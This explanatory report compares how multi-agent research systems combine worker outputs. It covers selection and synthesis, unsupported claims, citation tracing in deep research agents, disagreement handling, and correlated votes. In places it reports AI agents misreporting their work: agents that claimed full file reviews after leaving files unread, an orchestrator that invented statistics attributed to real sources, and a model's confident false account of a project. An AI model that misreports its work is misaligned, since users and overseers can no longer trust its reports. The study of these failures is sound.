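| Three copies of Opus | Judges select one | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku | Judges select one | 0.929 | 0.726 |

With the original judges, selection beat synthesis on all 42 tasks. Maryanskyy and colleagues concluded that developers should select one answer instead of synthesizing. They also found that replacing GPT-5.4 with Claude Haiku, a weaker and cheaper model, improved the result, but they hadn't planned that comparison in advance and called it exploratory.

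One weakness of the study is that the original judges also chose the answers in the selection condition, so they were partly grading their own choices. Independent judges, which had no part in the selection, found much smaller differences. Maryanskyy and colleagues say win rates shrank by 53 to 67%, but those percentages match the reduction in the gaps between conditions. The gap between selection and synthesis, for example, fell from 0.631 to 0.299. Synthesis still lost to Opus more often than it won, so the ranking held, but the original win rates of 0.810 for selection and 0.179 for synthesis overstate the difference.

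All the judges were language models, and there were no human ratings to compare theirs with. One of the three independent judges called 99.6% of its comparisons ties, and the researchers left it out of their main estimate. The independent judges also called every comparison involving the three copies of Opus a tie. Maryanskyy and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the copies' answers were practically identical, but for short stories and poems, it seems more likely that the judges couldn't detect differences in quality.

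The test of synthesis was also narrow. It used one prompt and one round, and Claude Sonnet wrote all the syntheses. Sonnet is a smaller model and a weaker writer than Opus, while the selection condition could always return an answer by Opus or another leading model. If Opus had written the syntheses, the test would have separated the effect of the method from that of the model.

The formula fits synthesis less well than selection. Maryanskyy and colleagues assumed that synthesis has an *s* of about 0, as if it produced an answer of average quality. The other studies' published averages give higher values, taking *M* as one worker's score and *O* as the score of the best of eight. One-round synthesis has an *s* of about 0.39 in Zhao and colleagues' first set of maths tests and 0.48 in Lee and colleagues' tests with GLM-4.7-Flash. AggLM reaches 0.62 and AggAgent 0.69. Selection by confidence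 reaches only 0.34 in the GLM-4.7-Flash tests.

Running several copies of one model can give an aggregator correct answers that a single copy would miss. In the same results, a single GLM-4.7-Flash worker answered 27% of the BrowseComp questions correctly, but at least one of eight workers was right on 59% of them.

The study suggests that if several strong models each write a complete answer and a good judge is available, keeping the best answer may well beat having a weaker model rewrite them all.

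### When the workers hold different parts

In all the experiments so far, every worker tried to answer the whole question. In a research system like Anthropic's, the workers usually have different subtasks, so selecting one output would discard most of the answer, however good the judge is.

The selection formula also fails here. Suppose five workers each answer a different fifth of a question perfectly, and quality is the share of the question answered. Every output then has a quality of 0.2, so *M* and *O* are equal and calculating *s* would require dividing by zero. The best possible selection covers 0.2 of the question, while a synthesis that lost a quarter of what the workers found would still cover 0.75.

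The closest evidence comes from DeepSearchQA, one of Lee and colleagues' benchmarks. Each answer is a list that counts as correct only if it is complete and has no wrong items. Every worker attempted the full list, but each could miss different items. One-round synthesis beat selection by confidence with GLM-4.7-Flash (46.0% against 35.3%) and Qwen3.5-122B (62.7% against 57.3%), but did slightly worse with MiniMax-M2.5 (62.0% against 64.0%). AggAgent beat both methods with all three models.

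None of these studies compares synthesis with concatenation or structured aggregation, the practical alternatives when workers have truly separate subtasks.

### What combining can produce that a single query cannot

If all the workers are copies of one model, a developer might be able to get the same result with one well-written prompt. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) analyses this question mathematically.

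An output can be described by how much it has of each of several characteristics, such as the share of a reading list devoted to each topic. A developer may not get the mixture they want from one query, because the prompt may be too coarse to specify it exactly or the model may be unable to produce it. For example, the model may be unable to give useful material without including some irrelevant material.

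In an example based on theirs, a developer wants a list of papers that is half complexity theory and half macroeconomics, but can ask only for "computer science" and "economics" in a prompt. Complexity theory papers count fully as computer science, and macroeconomics papers count fully as economics. Papers on mechanism design, which applies economic theory to the design of auctions and other systems, count 0.6 towards both. The list the developer wants scores 0.5 on each subject, but a list entirely of mechanism design papers scores 0.6 on each. A model that follows the prompt will therefore never choose the even split, whatever weight the prompt gives to the two subjects. Two queries, one for each subject, produce the two halves, and a program can join them.

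Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan proved that combining outputs can give something no single query could only if it works in at least one of these ways:

- *Feasibility expansion:* the combined output is one that the model cannot produce in a single response.
- *Support expansion:* the combined output has a characteristic that a worker's output lacks entirely, like the macroeconomics missing from the computer science list.
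- *Binding-set contraction:* a worker's output is at one of the model's limits, for example with as much irrelevant material as the limit allows, and the combined output is not.

Feasibility expansion alone is enough for a gain. Without it, the combined output has to differ from every worker's output in one of the other two ways, but even that doesn't guarantee a gain because the exact condition is stricter. Roughly, a single change has to separate the combined output from all the workers' outputs by a large enough margin.

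If a model has no limits on what it can produce, an aggregator that keeps only what the workers' outputs have in common never yields anything that a single query couldn't, however crude the prompts are. Adding outputs together can still help with such a model, as the reading list shows, so better models don't make every kind of combining pointless.

Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan tried the reading-list case with GPT-4o-mini. Joining the lists from two queries gave 43% complexity theory and 47% macroeconomics. The closest that any single prompt using the broad subject names came to this was 74% complexity theory and no macroeconomics. But when the prompt named the two narrow topics, one query gave about half of each. Combining only made up for a vague prompt here, and a developer who knew what to ask for could have skipped the second query.

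The theory covers which outputs are possible, but not whether they are accurate. Its list of characteristics can include hallucinations (content the model made up). Under its definition, an aggregator that adds something no worker wrote may also have produced an output that no single query could.

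## How synthesis comes to state facts that no worker produced

A synthesized answer consists of new sentences, and their wording doesn't show which of them rest on the workers' findings. Finding out requires comparing each claim with the workers' outputs. A claim that follows from a single worker's output is an *inherited claim*. A claim that follows only from several outputs together is a *derived claim*. A claim that doesn't follow even from all the outputs together is an *unsupported addition*.

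A synthesis of the drug findings could contain all three:

| Claim in the combined answer | Kind | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The label recommends halving the dose when kidney filtration is below 30 | Inherited | Worker C reported it |
| The registry's bleeding rate is one percentage point above the trial's | Derived | It needs A's 3.0% and B's 4.0% |
| Major bleeding affected 3.75% of 1,600 patients | Unsupported | The two studies defined major bleeding differently |
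| The halved dose is safe in severe kidney disease | Unsupported | C reported a recommendation and a lack of data below 15, but nothing about safety |

The doctor might have worked out the same pooled rate of 3.75% from the concatenated findings. In a synthesis, the error is hard to spot because the arithmetic is right and the problem lies in the studies' different definitions of a case. If a quarter of the registry's cases failed to meet the trial's narrower definition, the combined rate under that definition would be 48 of 1,600, or 3.0%. The aggregator could instead have made the derived claim that the two studies recorded 60 cases between them, each by its own definition.

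These labels, like entailment itself, don't settle whether a claim is true. Strict entailment also can't separate supported claims from unsupported ones when workers contradict each other. No situation makes both of their outputs true, so together the outputs entail every claim. In practice, a checker looks for particular passages that support the claim.

Much of the advantage of synthesis over concatenation comes from claims derived by comparing the workers' findings. A rule against stating anything new would remove these claims along with the unsupported additions.

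### How unsupported additions arise

Experiments or recorded cases support six of the eight routes below, though most of this evidence comes from tasks other than merging workers' outputs. The other two, pooling unlike numbers and adding a cause, are plausible but lack such evidence.

A model that has to write one coherent answer may invent a link between findings that only partly fit together. For example, it might write that the registry "confirms" the trial's bleeding rate in everyday practice. Neither A nor B made that comparison, and under the trial's definition the registry's rate could be well below 4.0%. *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (2026) documents a more serious form in debates between agents, where the synthesizing model supplied its own logic to connect incompatible positions.

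Pooling unlike numbers produces claims like the 3.75%. Adding the counts looks useful, and the model may not apply the warning about definitions, which is in a separate sentence, to the sum. *MELD* (2026), which describes a method for merging the memories of several agents, uses the term *false merge* for the general error of turning two distinct facts into one. In its example, the method keeps a US retention rule separate from an EU one, even if the wording is the same, because they apply in different jurisdictions. This explains the danger but doesn't measure how often language models pool numbers wrongly.

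Synthesis can also merge two things that share a name. Suppose worker A read a trial of the drug as a tablet and worker C read the label for an injection. A report that calls both "the drug" could then apply the injection's dosing rule to the tablet, although both workers were right. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) shows that models can combine true facts about different people with the same name into a false biography. Checking each fact separately could miss the error, because each fact is true of one of those people. The experiment used 500 names from Wikipedia chosen for their ambiguity, each shared by 4.6 entries on average, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

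Leaving something out can also create a new claim. "In the trial, 12 of 400 treated patients had major bleeding" describes one group of people. Shortened to "3% of patients on this drug have major bleeding", it covers everyone who takes the drug. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B stated broader conclusions than the originals in 26 to 73% of cases, and most models did this even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Newer models tended to do worse. All ten models are now old, and each summary covered a single text, so the rates may not carry over to a current aggregator.

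If the workers' outputs leave a gap, the model may fill it from memory. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors in reports by three deep research systems and found a likely case. A sentence about Japanese consumers' willingness to pay for food safety contained two points missing from everything the orchestrator had received. Some of this material was on the page the sentence cited, which suggests that the model already knew it.

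Models can readily write about a topic that their inputs don't cover. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) asked five models to summarize what a set of documents said about a topic that none of them discussed. The prompt told the models to answer "No insights found" if they found nothing relevant. GPT-4o still wrote a summary about 44% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo about 79%, and the models generally did so more often when given more documents. Some of that content may have come from other parts of the documents rather than from the models' memory.

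A model's training can also override a finding in its input. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model received documents whose claims conflicted with its training. When asked about them directly, it reported the claims faithfully in 66.7% of cases, 32 percentage points below its rate for documents that agreed with its training. The figure fell to 10.3% when the model reasoned step by step first, and it often treated the document as a parody or a thought experiment. It also treated correct but counterintuitive claims as suspect, so an aggregator may misreport a worker's finding that is true but surprising. However, the experiment used single documents, and an aggregator might treat a worker's output differently from a document from an unknown source.

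Adding a cause may be the most natural of these errors because an explanation makes an answer more useful. A synthesis might state that the registry's bleeding rate is higher because its definition of bleeding is broader. Workers A and B reported the two rates, and B reported the broader definition, but no worker showed that the definition explains the difference. The registry's patients may also have been older or taken other drugs that cause bleeding. The explanation sounds like a careful reading of the findings and could well be right.

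In the last route, the claim stays the same but is attached to the wrong source. Hirsch and colleagues found a worker's note on the accounting firm PwC which stated that a billion-dollar investment in AI was roughly 0.5% of annual fee income. The note cited a press release that gave the investment but not the percentage, which came from two other documents. The citation was wrong even if the percentage was right, because citing a source implies that it contains the claim. In another report, the orchestrator wrote that an OECD survey "reports" certain shares of pension money in infrastructure. A worker had found the figures elsewhere but cited the survey for them, and the orchestrator turned that mistaken citation into a false statement about the survey.

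### Testing each agent against its own inputs

Any agent that worked on a report could have introduced an unsupported claim in it. Hirsch and colleagues therefore tested each agent only against what that agent had received. An agent that invents a finding fails this test, but agents that accurately repeat the finding do not.

They applied the test to Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three top-ranked open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark of research questions. In all three, searchers condense web pages, researchers write notes from the condensed material, and an orchestrator produces the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter that drafts the report for the orchestrator to edit.

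For each sentence that needs a citation, the test has five steps:

1. A judging model, GPT-5 mini, copies out every passage in the agent's inputs that supports the sentence. The passages have to match the inputs word for word. If they don't fully support the sentence when read together, the sentence is a *hallucination*.
2. The judge works out which citations belong to each passage.
3. It removes the passages that have no citation. If the remaining ones no longer support the sentence, the error is *uncited input reliance*.
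4. It works out which citations belong to the sentence. If there are none, the error is *uncited output*.
5. It keeps only passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these don't support the sentence, it has *insufficient citations*.

The test stops at the first error, so each sentence gets at most one label. In the drug example, the four errors could look like this:

| Error | Example in the combined answer |
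| --- | --- |
| Hallucination | The halved dose is safe in severe kidney disease, with a citation to the label |
| Uncited input reliance | The registry's rate is 4.0%, from a note in which worker B gave no source |
| Uncited output | The trial's rate is 3.0%, without the citation that worker A supplied |
| Insufficient citations | The registry's rate is one point above the trial's, with a citation only to the trial |

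A hallucination in this sense is close to an unsupported addition. But the test works on whole sentences, so a sentence with three sound claims and one invented detail can count as a hallucination. Some small additions may also go undetected, because the judge is instructed to count a sentence as supported if "most information" in it has backing. Sentences that pass the first step can be inherited or derived, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two.

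To check the judge, Hirsch and colleagues had graduate students label 50 sentences from AI-Q. Two students labelled each sentence, and a third decided when they disagreed. The judge's label matched the final human label on 76% of the sentences. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.62 between the judge and the students and 0.71 between the first two students, so the judge did somewhat worse than a second person would have. The students labelled no sentences from the other two systems.

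### Single documents and several documents

Hirsch and colleagues first measured how often each agent made mistakes on 20 questions, using up to ten sentences or extracts per agent for each question. The table gives the percentage of these that had any of the errors.

| What the agent wrote | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extracts from one document | 3.8 | 6.4 | – |
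| Summary of one document | – | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Summary of several search results | 62.0 | – | – |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Reporter's draft | – | 61.6 | – |
| Orchestrator's final text | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

Output based on one document was far more reliable than notes that combined several. This is partly because a text with only one possible source offers few chances to cite the wrong one. For extracts, the researchers checked only whether the document supported them.

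The agents also ran different models. AI-Q used GPT-5.2 as its orchestrator and the much smaller Nemotron Nano 30B for its researchers, which may explain why its final text had fewer mistakes than the notes behind it. MS-Agent likewise gave its orchestrator the strongest model. TrajectoryKit allows a better comparison because it ran the small open model gpt-oss-20b in every role. Its error rate rose from 14.9% for summaries of one page to 50.0% for notes and 92.5% for the final report, and most errors at every stage were hallucinations. Combining material therefore seems harder than summarizing a single page, even when the same model does both.

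The number of sources may matter less once there are several. When Belem and colleagues increased the number of documents from two to ten, the share of unwanted content in most models' summaries changed by no more than about 5 percentage points. That share was already high, at up to 45% for news and 75% for conversations, but it includes off-topic, repeated and overly generic points, so it does not measure how often models invent facts. When the prompt asked only for information common to several documents, the share rose by about 10 points for news and 4 for conversations. An aggregator that has to find what its workers' results have in common has a similar task.

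Hallucinations made up 79% of the mistakes in the notes from AI-Q's researcher agents, but only 31% of the orchestrator's mistakes. Multiplying these shares by the mistake rates shows that about 56% of the sampled sentences in the notes contained hallucinations, compared with 10% in the final text. The orchestrator was therefore working from notes in which roughly half the factual sentences went beyond the search results.

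### Which errors reached the final report

Agents discard much of what other agents write, so a bad note may do no harm. Hirsch and colleagues also started from the finished reports and looked for sentences that needed a citation but whose cited sources didn't support them. *Citation recall* is the share of sentences needing a citation that do have this support. For each failing sentence, they tested the last agent first. If it had made an error, they attributed the failure to it and stopped. Otherwise they repeated the test on the agent that had written the supporting passage.

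| System | Citation recall | Errors attributed to the orchestrator | Hallucinations among all errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

In AI-Q, the orchestrator made 200 errors and the researchers made 35. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors, or some 60 across the 20 reports, were hallucinations. The other 70% were citation errors, in which the orchestrator had support for its sentence but lost or mishandled the citation. A reader who opened the cited page could not confirm either kind, but only the hallucinations count as unsupported additions.

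The 84.7% probably overstates the orchestrator's part in AI-Q's false claims. The tracing stops at the first error it finds, so a claim that a researcher invented counts as the orchestrator's error if the orchestrator also dropped the citation. The orchestrator also writes last, so every mistake left in its text reaches the reader, while many of the researchers' mistakes stay in unused notes.

MS-Agent's orchestrator made almost only citation errors. Its reports sometimes cited the identifier of an internal note, which means nothing to a reader. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator instead repeatedly made up precise statistics and attributed them to real sources. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on the benchmark's general measure of quality, so a quality score can evidently miss invented numbers.

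Hirsch and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to the strength of the models, since the three systems have similar designs. They acknowledge that they didn't run one system with different models to test this.

Some false claims reached the reader without the orchestrator adding anything. In one case, a search tool's summary contained a made-up commitment by the US Space Force to share tracking data. A researcher repeated it with links to real articles, and the orchestrator repeated the researcher. Judged only against its inputs, the orchestrator had passed on a properly cited claim. In another case, a researcher invented a procedure for scheduling changes to a computing cluster, including commands that don't exist in the official documentation. The orchestrator reduced this to a vague recommendation that kept the false idea and the link but removed the commands, which an expert might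 have recognized as wrong.

Workers can also misreport their own work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59 to 96% of those runs ended in a misleading report that either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. The study didn't test synthesis, but if a worker falsely reports "I checked every file and found no problem", nothing in that text shows the aggregator that files were skipped.

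### Two attempts to improve citations

Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q. The first replaced the researchers' notes with extracts from the pages that the notes cited, so each passage the orchestrator read came from a single document. The second added a sentence to the orchestrator's prompt telling it not to use information without a citation. They ran each version on 50 questions. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the sentences they accompany, and the figures after ± are standard errors.

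| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Instruction about citations | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

The gain in recall is about 5 points, which is small next to standard errors of 3 to 4 points on each score, though Hirsch and colleagues call it substantial. If the versions had answered separate sets of questions, the gain would be about one standard error of the difference, which chance could easily produce. All versions answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question might give a clearer result, but the researchers published no such comparison. The evidence that using extracts raises precision is stronger, with a rise of nearly two standard errors.

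The instruction changed the orchestrator's mix of errors. Sentences without any citation fell from 48% of its errors to 13%, but citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%, so incomplete citations and reliance on uncited notes together must have made up a larger share. Hallucinations also rose from about 30% of errors to 40%, although the number of hallucinations may not have risen. Telling a model to cite its claims seems to produce more citations but do little to stop it from inventing claims.

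Extracts address the problem more directly because they prevent the researchers' made-up claims from reaching the orchestrator. They also remove the correct conclusions that the researchers drew by comparing pages. Report quality hardly changed, so this loss was apparently small on these questions.

### Fabrication in commercial research agents

Hirsch and colleagues could inspect every message between agents because the systems above are open-source. Less of this process is visible in commercial products. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the visible steps of five commercial research agents from their web pages and also included an open-source agent from Salesforce.

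The researchers split the agents' intermediate summaries and final reports into single claims. If the cited documents didn't support a claim, they searched everything else the agent had retrieved. They counted the claim as *misattribution* (a moved citation) if they found support there, and as *fabrication* if they found none. The figures are percentages of all claims.

| Agent | Fabrication | Misattribution |
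| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Salesforce | 10.6 | 21.4 |
| Gemini | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Qwen | 11.5 | 11.4 |
| OpenAI | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| Grok | 15.1 | 12.6 |

These rates come from DeepHalluBench, a set of 100 deliberately difficult questions. Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of them because two other agents had hallucinated most on them, and altered the other 25 so that they had no answer. Ordinary questions would probably produce lower rates. The small differences between agents mean little, since the claim checker was right on 95.2% of claims in one standard fact-checking test and 87.3% in another. The counts also include intermediate summaries, so they don't measure the final synthesis alone.

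Zhan and colleagues classify both fabrication and misattribution as *grounding* errors. Their other three categories are neglecting useful evidence, misunderstanding or ignoring part of the question, and basing later steps on earlier hallucinations. The last was rare, affecting at most 1.8% of planned steps. When errors spread in Gemini and OpenAI's agent, more than 57% of the original mistakes came from the first third of the research.

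The agents also tended to neglect evidence that appeared in few places. Among findings of similar relevance, they ignored 84% of small groups of matching passages and 74% of large ones. A synthesis may therefore have a gap even when an agent has already retrieved the material to fill it.

The unanswerable questions show how hard it is to get a model to say that information is missing. Gemini recognized none of the 25 as unanswerable and Grok recognized two, even though an agent got credit if either of two attempts was right. An agent can easily avoid inventing facts by refusing to answer, but that is not very useful. Salesforce's agent recognized 20 of the unanswerable questions but answered none of the 25 comparable questions that had answers. OpenAI's agent got 7 right in each group.

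Stronger models do not remove the problem entirely. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which Claude Fable 5 produced accurate tables from a project's result files, but also gave three false or unverified accounts of how the project worked. It misdescribed what one program did, stated that the study lacked a component, and based its analysis of likely criticisms on a design it had not checked. It presented these accounts as confidently as the measured numbers. The researcher noticed inconsistencies and went back to the source documents. A single session can't provide an error rate, but it illustrates why accurate figures are a poor reason to trust the explanation beside them.

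### When synthesis corrects the workers

In an example from Liu and colleagues, who developed Parallel-Synthesis, the synthesizing model weighed its workers' evidence instead of repeating it. Three workers had to find a character's reply in a video. One couldn't get the transcript, another found the reply through a web search, and the third answered from memory. The synthesizing model discounted the failed attempt and gave the answer that the other two supported. However, it counted the third worker's memory as confirmation, though memory is weaker evidence than a second source.

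*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) measured correction on a larger scale, using 500 chains of two or three agents on topics such as vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent after the first read the question and all earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. The agents worked in sequence, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about merging the outputs of parallel workers.

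The researchers split each answer into claims and scored them from 0 to 1 by comparing them with reference facts and using a judging model. Lower scores meant less hallucination. In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

To see why both fell, they matched claims between consecutive answers. The later agent corrected 35.2% of the tracked claims and made another 19.4% less wrong. It preserved a hallucination in 21.3% and made one worse in 7.3%. It also deleted 11.4% of the claims and "overcorrected" 3.8%, distorting or removing something true. Rewriting removed many errors, but some of the improvement came from writing less.

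Differences between the models also explain part of the improvement. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always wrote first in the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct third. The last answer's score of 0.272 is also LLaMA's average score, so the main result can't separate the benefit of rewriting from the choice of the final model. In a smaller comparison of different orders, GPT-5.3's answers scored 0.326 or 0.338 when it came last in a chain of three, compared with about 0.418 when it went first. Reading earlier answers seems to have helped GPT-5.3, though by less than the headline improvement.

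### True additions

A fact that no worker reported can also be correct and useful. For example, a synthesis of the drug findings might add that weak kidneys can clear a drug more slowly, which is a common reason for reducing a dose. The doctor would probably find nothing wrong with this. The sentence about Japanese consumers was a mixed case, because the cited page supported some of what the orchestrator had added.

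Deleting every claim that the workers' outputs don't entail would remove the claim that the halved dose is safe, but it would also remove the useful explanation about kidneys. Detecting bad content automatically is also unreliable. Belem and colleagues tried five simple ways of cleaning up finished summaries, some with fixed rules and some with a language model. These reduced unwanted content by at most 7 percentage points and removed up to 6% of the relevant information.

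## What happens when workers disagree

Workers can return conflicting findings even when none of them made a mistake. The two bleeding rates in the drug example are based on different definitions, so an aggregator that tries to pick the correct rate will discard a sound finding.

### Kinds of disagreement

*DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) classifies conflicts between search results partly by whether one person could reasonably accept all the answers at once, in which case it calls them complementary. In the drug example, the trial's 3.0% and the registry's 4.0% are complementary as long as each comes with its definition of bleeding. Opposing research findings are not complementary, and outdated information is a separate category. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) reproduces a prompt for sorting these conflicts, and the prompt links complementary answers to underspecified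 questions. The orchestrator could have reduced the problem by telling workers A and B which definition to look for.

For any kind of disagreement, concatenation leaves both findings in the text, and the reader has to notice that they conflict. The table shows what the other methods are likely to do.

| Disagreement | Example | Voting | LLM synthesis | Structured merge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
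| Values | Two workers read the same trial and report 12 and 21 cases | Ties unless a third worker reads the trial | May pick one number or write "12 to 21" | Finds two values for one field and flags them |
| Scopes | One rate covers all adults, another only those over 75 | Discards a rate that is right for its group | May give one rate for everyone | Keeps both if the records state the population |
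| Dates | An old label gives the full dose, the current one half | Picks the old dose if more workers found the old label | May prefer the current label if the workers gave dates | Can follow a rule that the latest label wins |
| Definitions | The trial and the registry define bleeding differently | Treats the rates as rival answers | May explain the difference or average the rates | Keeps the rates apart if the records state the definition |
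| Silence | One worker reports a liver warning and two don't mention the liver | Drops the warning if silence counts against it | May omit the warning or imply that everyone found it | Keeps the warning with its one source |

A worker's silence is the easiest of these to misread. It is some evidence against the warning if the worker searched for liver problems and found none, but not if the worker never searched. The outputs look the same in both cases unless workers also report what they searched for.

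### The Active Provenance Gate

A synthesis can explain why two findings differ, but it can also invent a compromise that no worker proposed. *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* tested a way to catch such compromises. The researchers simulated a crisis committee whose agents debate how to use a fixed budget, and caused deadlocks with shocks such as conflicting sensor data. A language model then wrote up the outcome, and the *Active Provenance Gate* checked the text before publication:

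1. A program collects the debate transcript, the documents the agents retrieved and their private notes into a fixed body of evidence.
2. Gemini 3 Flash writes a synthesis.
3. A separate auditor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checks whether the evidence entails each sentence and lists the sentences that fail.
4. If at least 95% of the sentences pass, the program publishes the synthesis.
5. If not, Flash gets the list and has to remove or neutralize the unsupported statements. It has three attempts in all.
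6. If the last attempt fails, the program publishes a "divergence report" instead, which lists the unresolved claims and the sources that seem to conflict.

The score in step 4 is called *provenance fidelity* (PF):

PF = number of supported sentences / total number of sentences

At a threshold of 0.95, a text of fewer than 20 sentences fails if one sentence is unsupported.

The main experiment used 90 simulated debates.

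| | High conflict | Low conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average fidelity of the first draft | 0.288 | 0.183 |
| Average fidelity after the repairs | 0.617 | 0.586 |
| Cases that ended in a divergence report | 75% | 60% |

The repairs more than doubled the average fidelity, but most cases still failed. The averages also imply that the failed cases still scored poorly. Under high conflict, the quarter of cases that passed scored at least 0.95, so the failed cases can't have averaged more than about 0.51. Under low conflict, the failed cases can't have averaged more than about 0.34.

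The results depended heavily on the auditor. When Flash audited its own syntheses, it wrongly approved 85.6% of the unsafe compromises. Pro gave the same texts an average fidelity of 0.300 and rejected 63.3% of the outputs for which no reconciliation was possible, which suggests that it still let more than a third through. Pro is both a different model and a stronger one, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the improvement came from using a different model or a stronger one.

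The researchers also asked 33 people, mostly students and graduates in technical subjects, to compare the gate's output with an ordinary synthesis. Two thirds found the ordinary synthesis more fluent and diplomatic. In a completely deadlocked scenario, 75.8% judged the gate's divergence report more faithful to the evidence. The average trust rating was 3.27 out of 5 for the report and 2.45 for the compromise that the ordinary synthesis invented. In a second scenario, about allocating energy, trust was similar for both. The participants could see the debate records, so the study doesn't show that people would distrust an invented compromise if they saw only the finished text.

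The experiment's design makes the gate's benefit hard to judge. The researchers wanted to imitate decisions under time pressure, so they gave the writing model no option to report that there was no agreement. A model that has to produce a consensus where none exists can hardly avoid inventing one. An instruction allowing it to answer "no agreement" might have prevented many of the failures with almost no extra work, but the study didn't test one.

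Pro also flagged unsupported sentences for the writer and then scored the revision, so part of the improvement may only reflect Flash adapting its text to Pro's judgments. The researchers acknowledge this circularity and that the debates and shocks were artificial. They had no human labels to compare with Pro's.

The starting fidelity scores are also puzzling because they were lower under low conflict than under high conflict. If conflict causes models to invent agreement, the reverse should be true. The researchers write that an ordinary summarizer works as intended when conflict is mild, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 0.183.

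Fidelity also doesn't measure omissions. "In the trial, 3.0% of treated patients had major bleeding" would score a perfect 1.0, even though it hides the disagreement by leaving out the registry. And because the gate compares the synthesis only with the debate, a false statement that all the agents had accepted would pass.

### How much agreement is worth

Agreement among workers is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. Suppose a question has two possible answers that are initially equally likely, and each worker is right 80% of the time. After one worker answers, the odds that the answer is correct are 4 to 1. If three workers reach the same answer independently, the odds are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. If the second and third workers copied the first, the odds are still 4 to 1. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about vote counts, which are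 the same whether the votes come from separate assessments or from one confident mistake that spread through the group.

Most real cases are somewhere in between. A standard formula converts *n* correlated votes into an *effective number* of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is the average correlation between the workers' errors. It is 0 if one worker being wrong makes another no more or less likely to be wrong, and 1 if they all fail on exactly the same questions. With five workers and ρ = 0.5, the effective number of votes is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 5/3, or about 1.7. Adding more workers hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

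The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each of *n* workers is right with probability *p*, the variance of the share of correct workers is p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For independent workers it would be p(1 − p)/n, so the correlation ρ has the same effect as dividing *n* by 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

Researchers have measured ρ mostly for language models acting as judges, which classify texts or choose the better of two answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested five small open models with two prompts each, and six leading commercial models, three of them from Google's Gemini family. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data.

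| Panel | Votes | Average ρ | Effective votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kohli's nine models | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues' open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

In Kohli's main test, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

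Using models from different companies doesn't reliably prevent correlated errors. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. But Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among leading models, with correlations of 0.40 between Gemini models and 0.42 between models from different providers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors.

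The effective number measures how much independent information a panel provides, and a panel with few effective votes can still be accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 together had only 1.4 effective votes, but their majority was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed panel of 11 strong and weak models had 3.8 effective votes and was right 91.5% of the time. Measuring ρ requires questions with known answers. As *SCAFFOLD* (2026) points out, the formula doesn't directly apply when the correlation is unknown, as it usually is in open-ended research.

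### Three workers, one source

Suppose three workers report a bleeding rate of 4.0%, which they all took from the same registry. If the registry miscounted, all three are wrong. For that error, ρ is 1, and the formula gives 3 / (1 + 2), or one effective vote.

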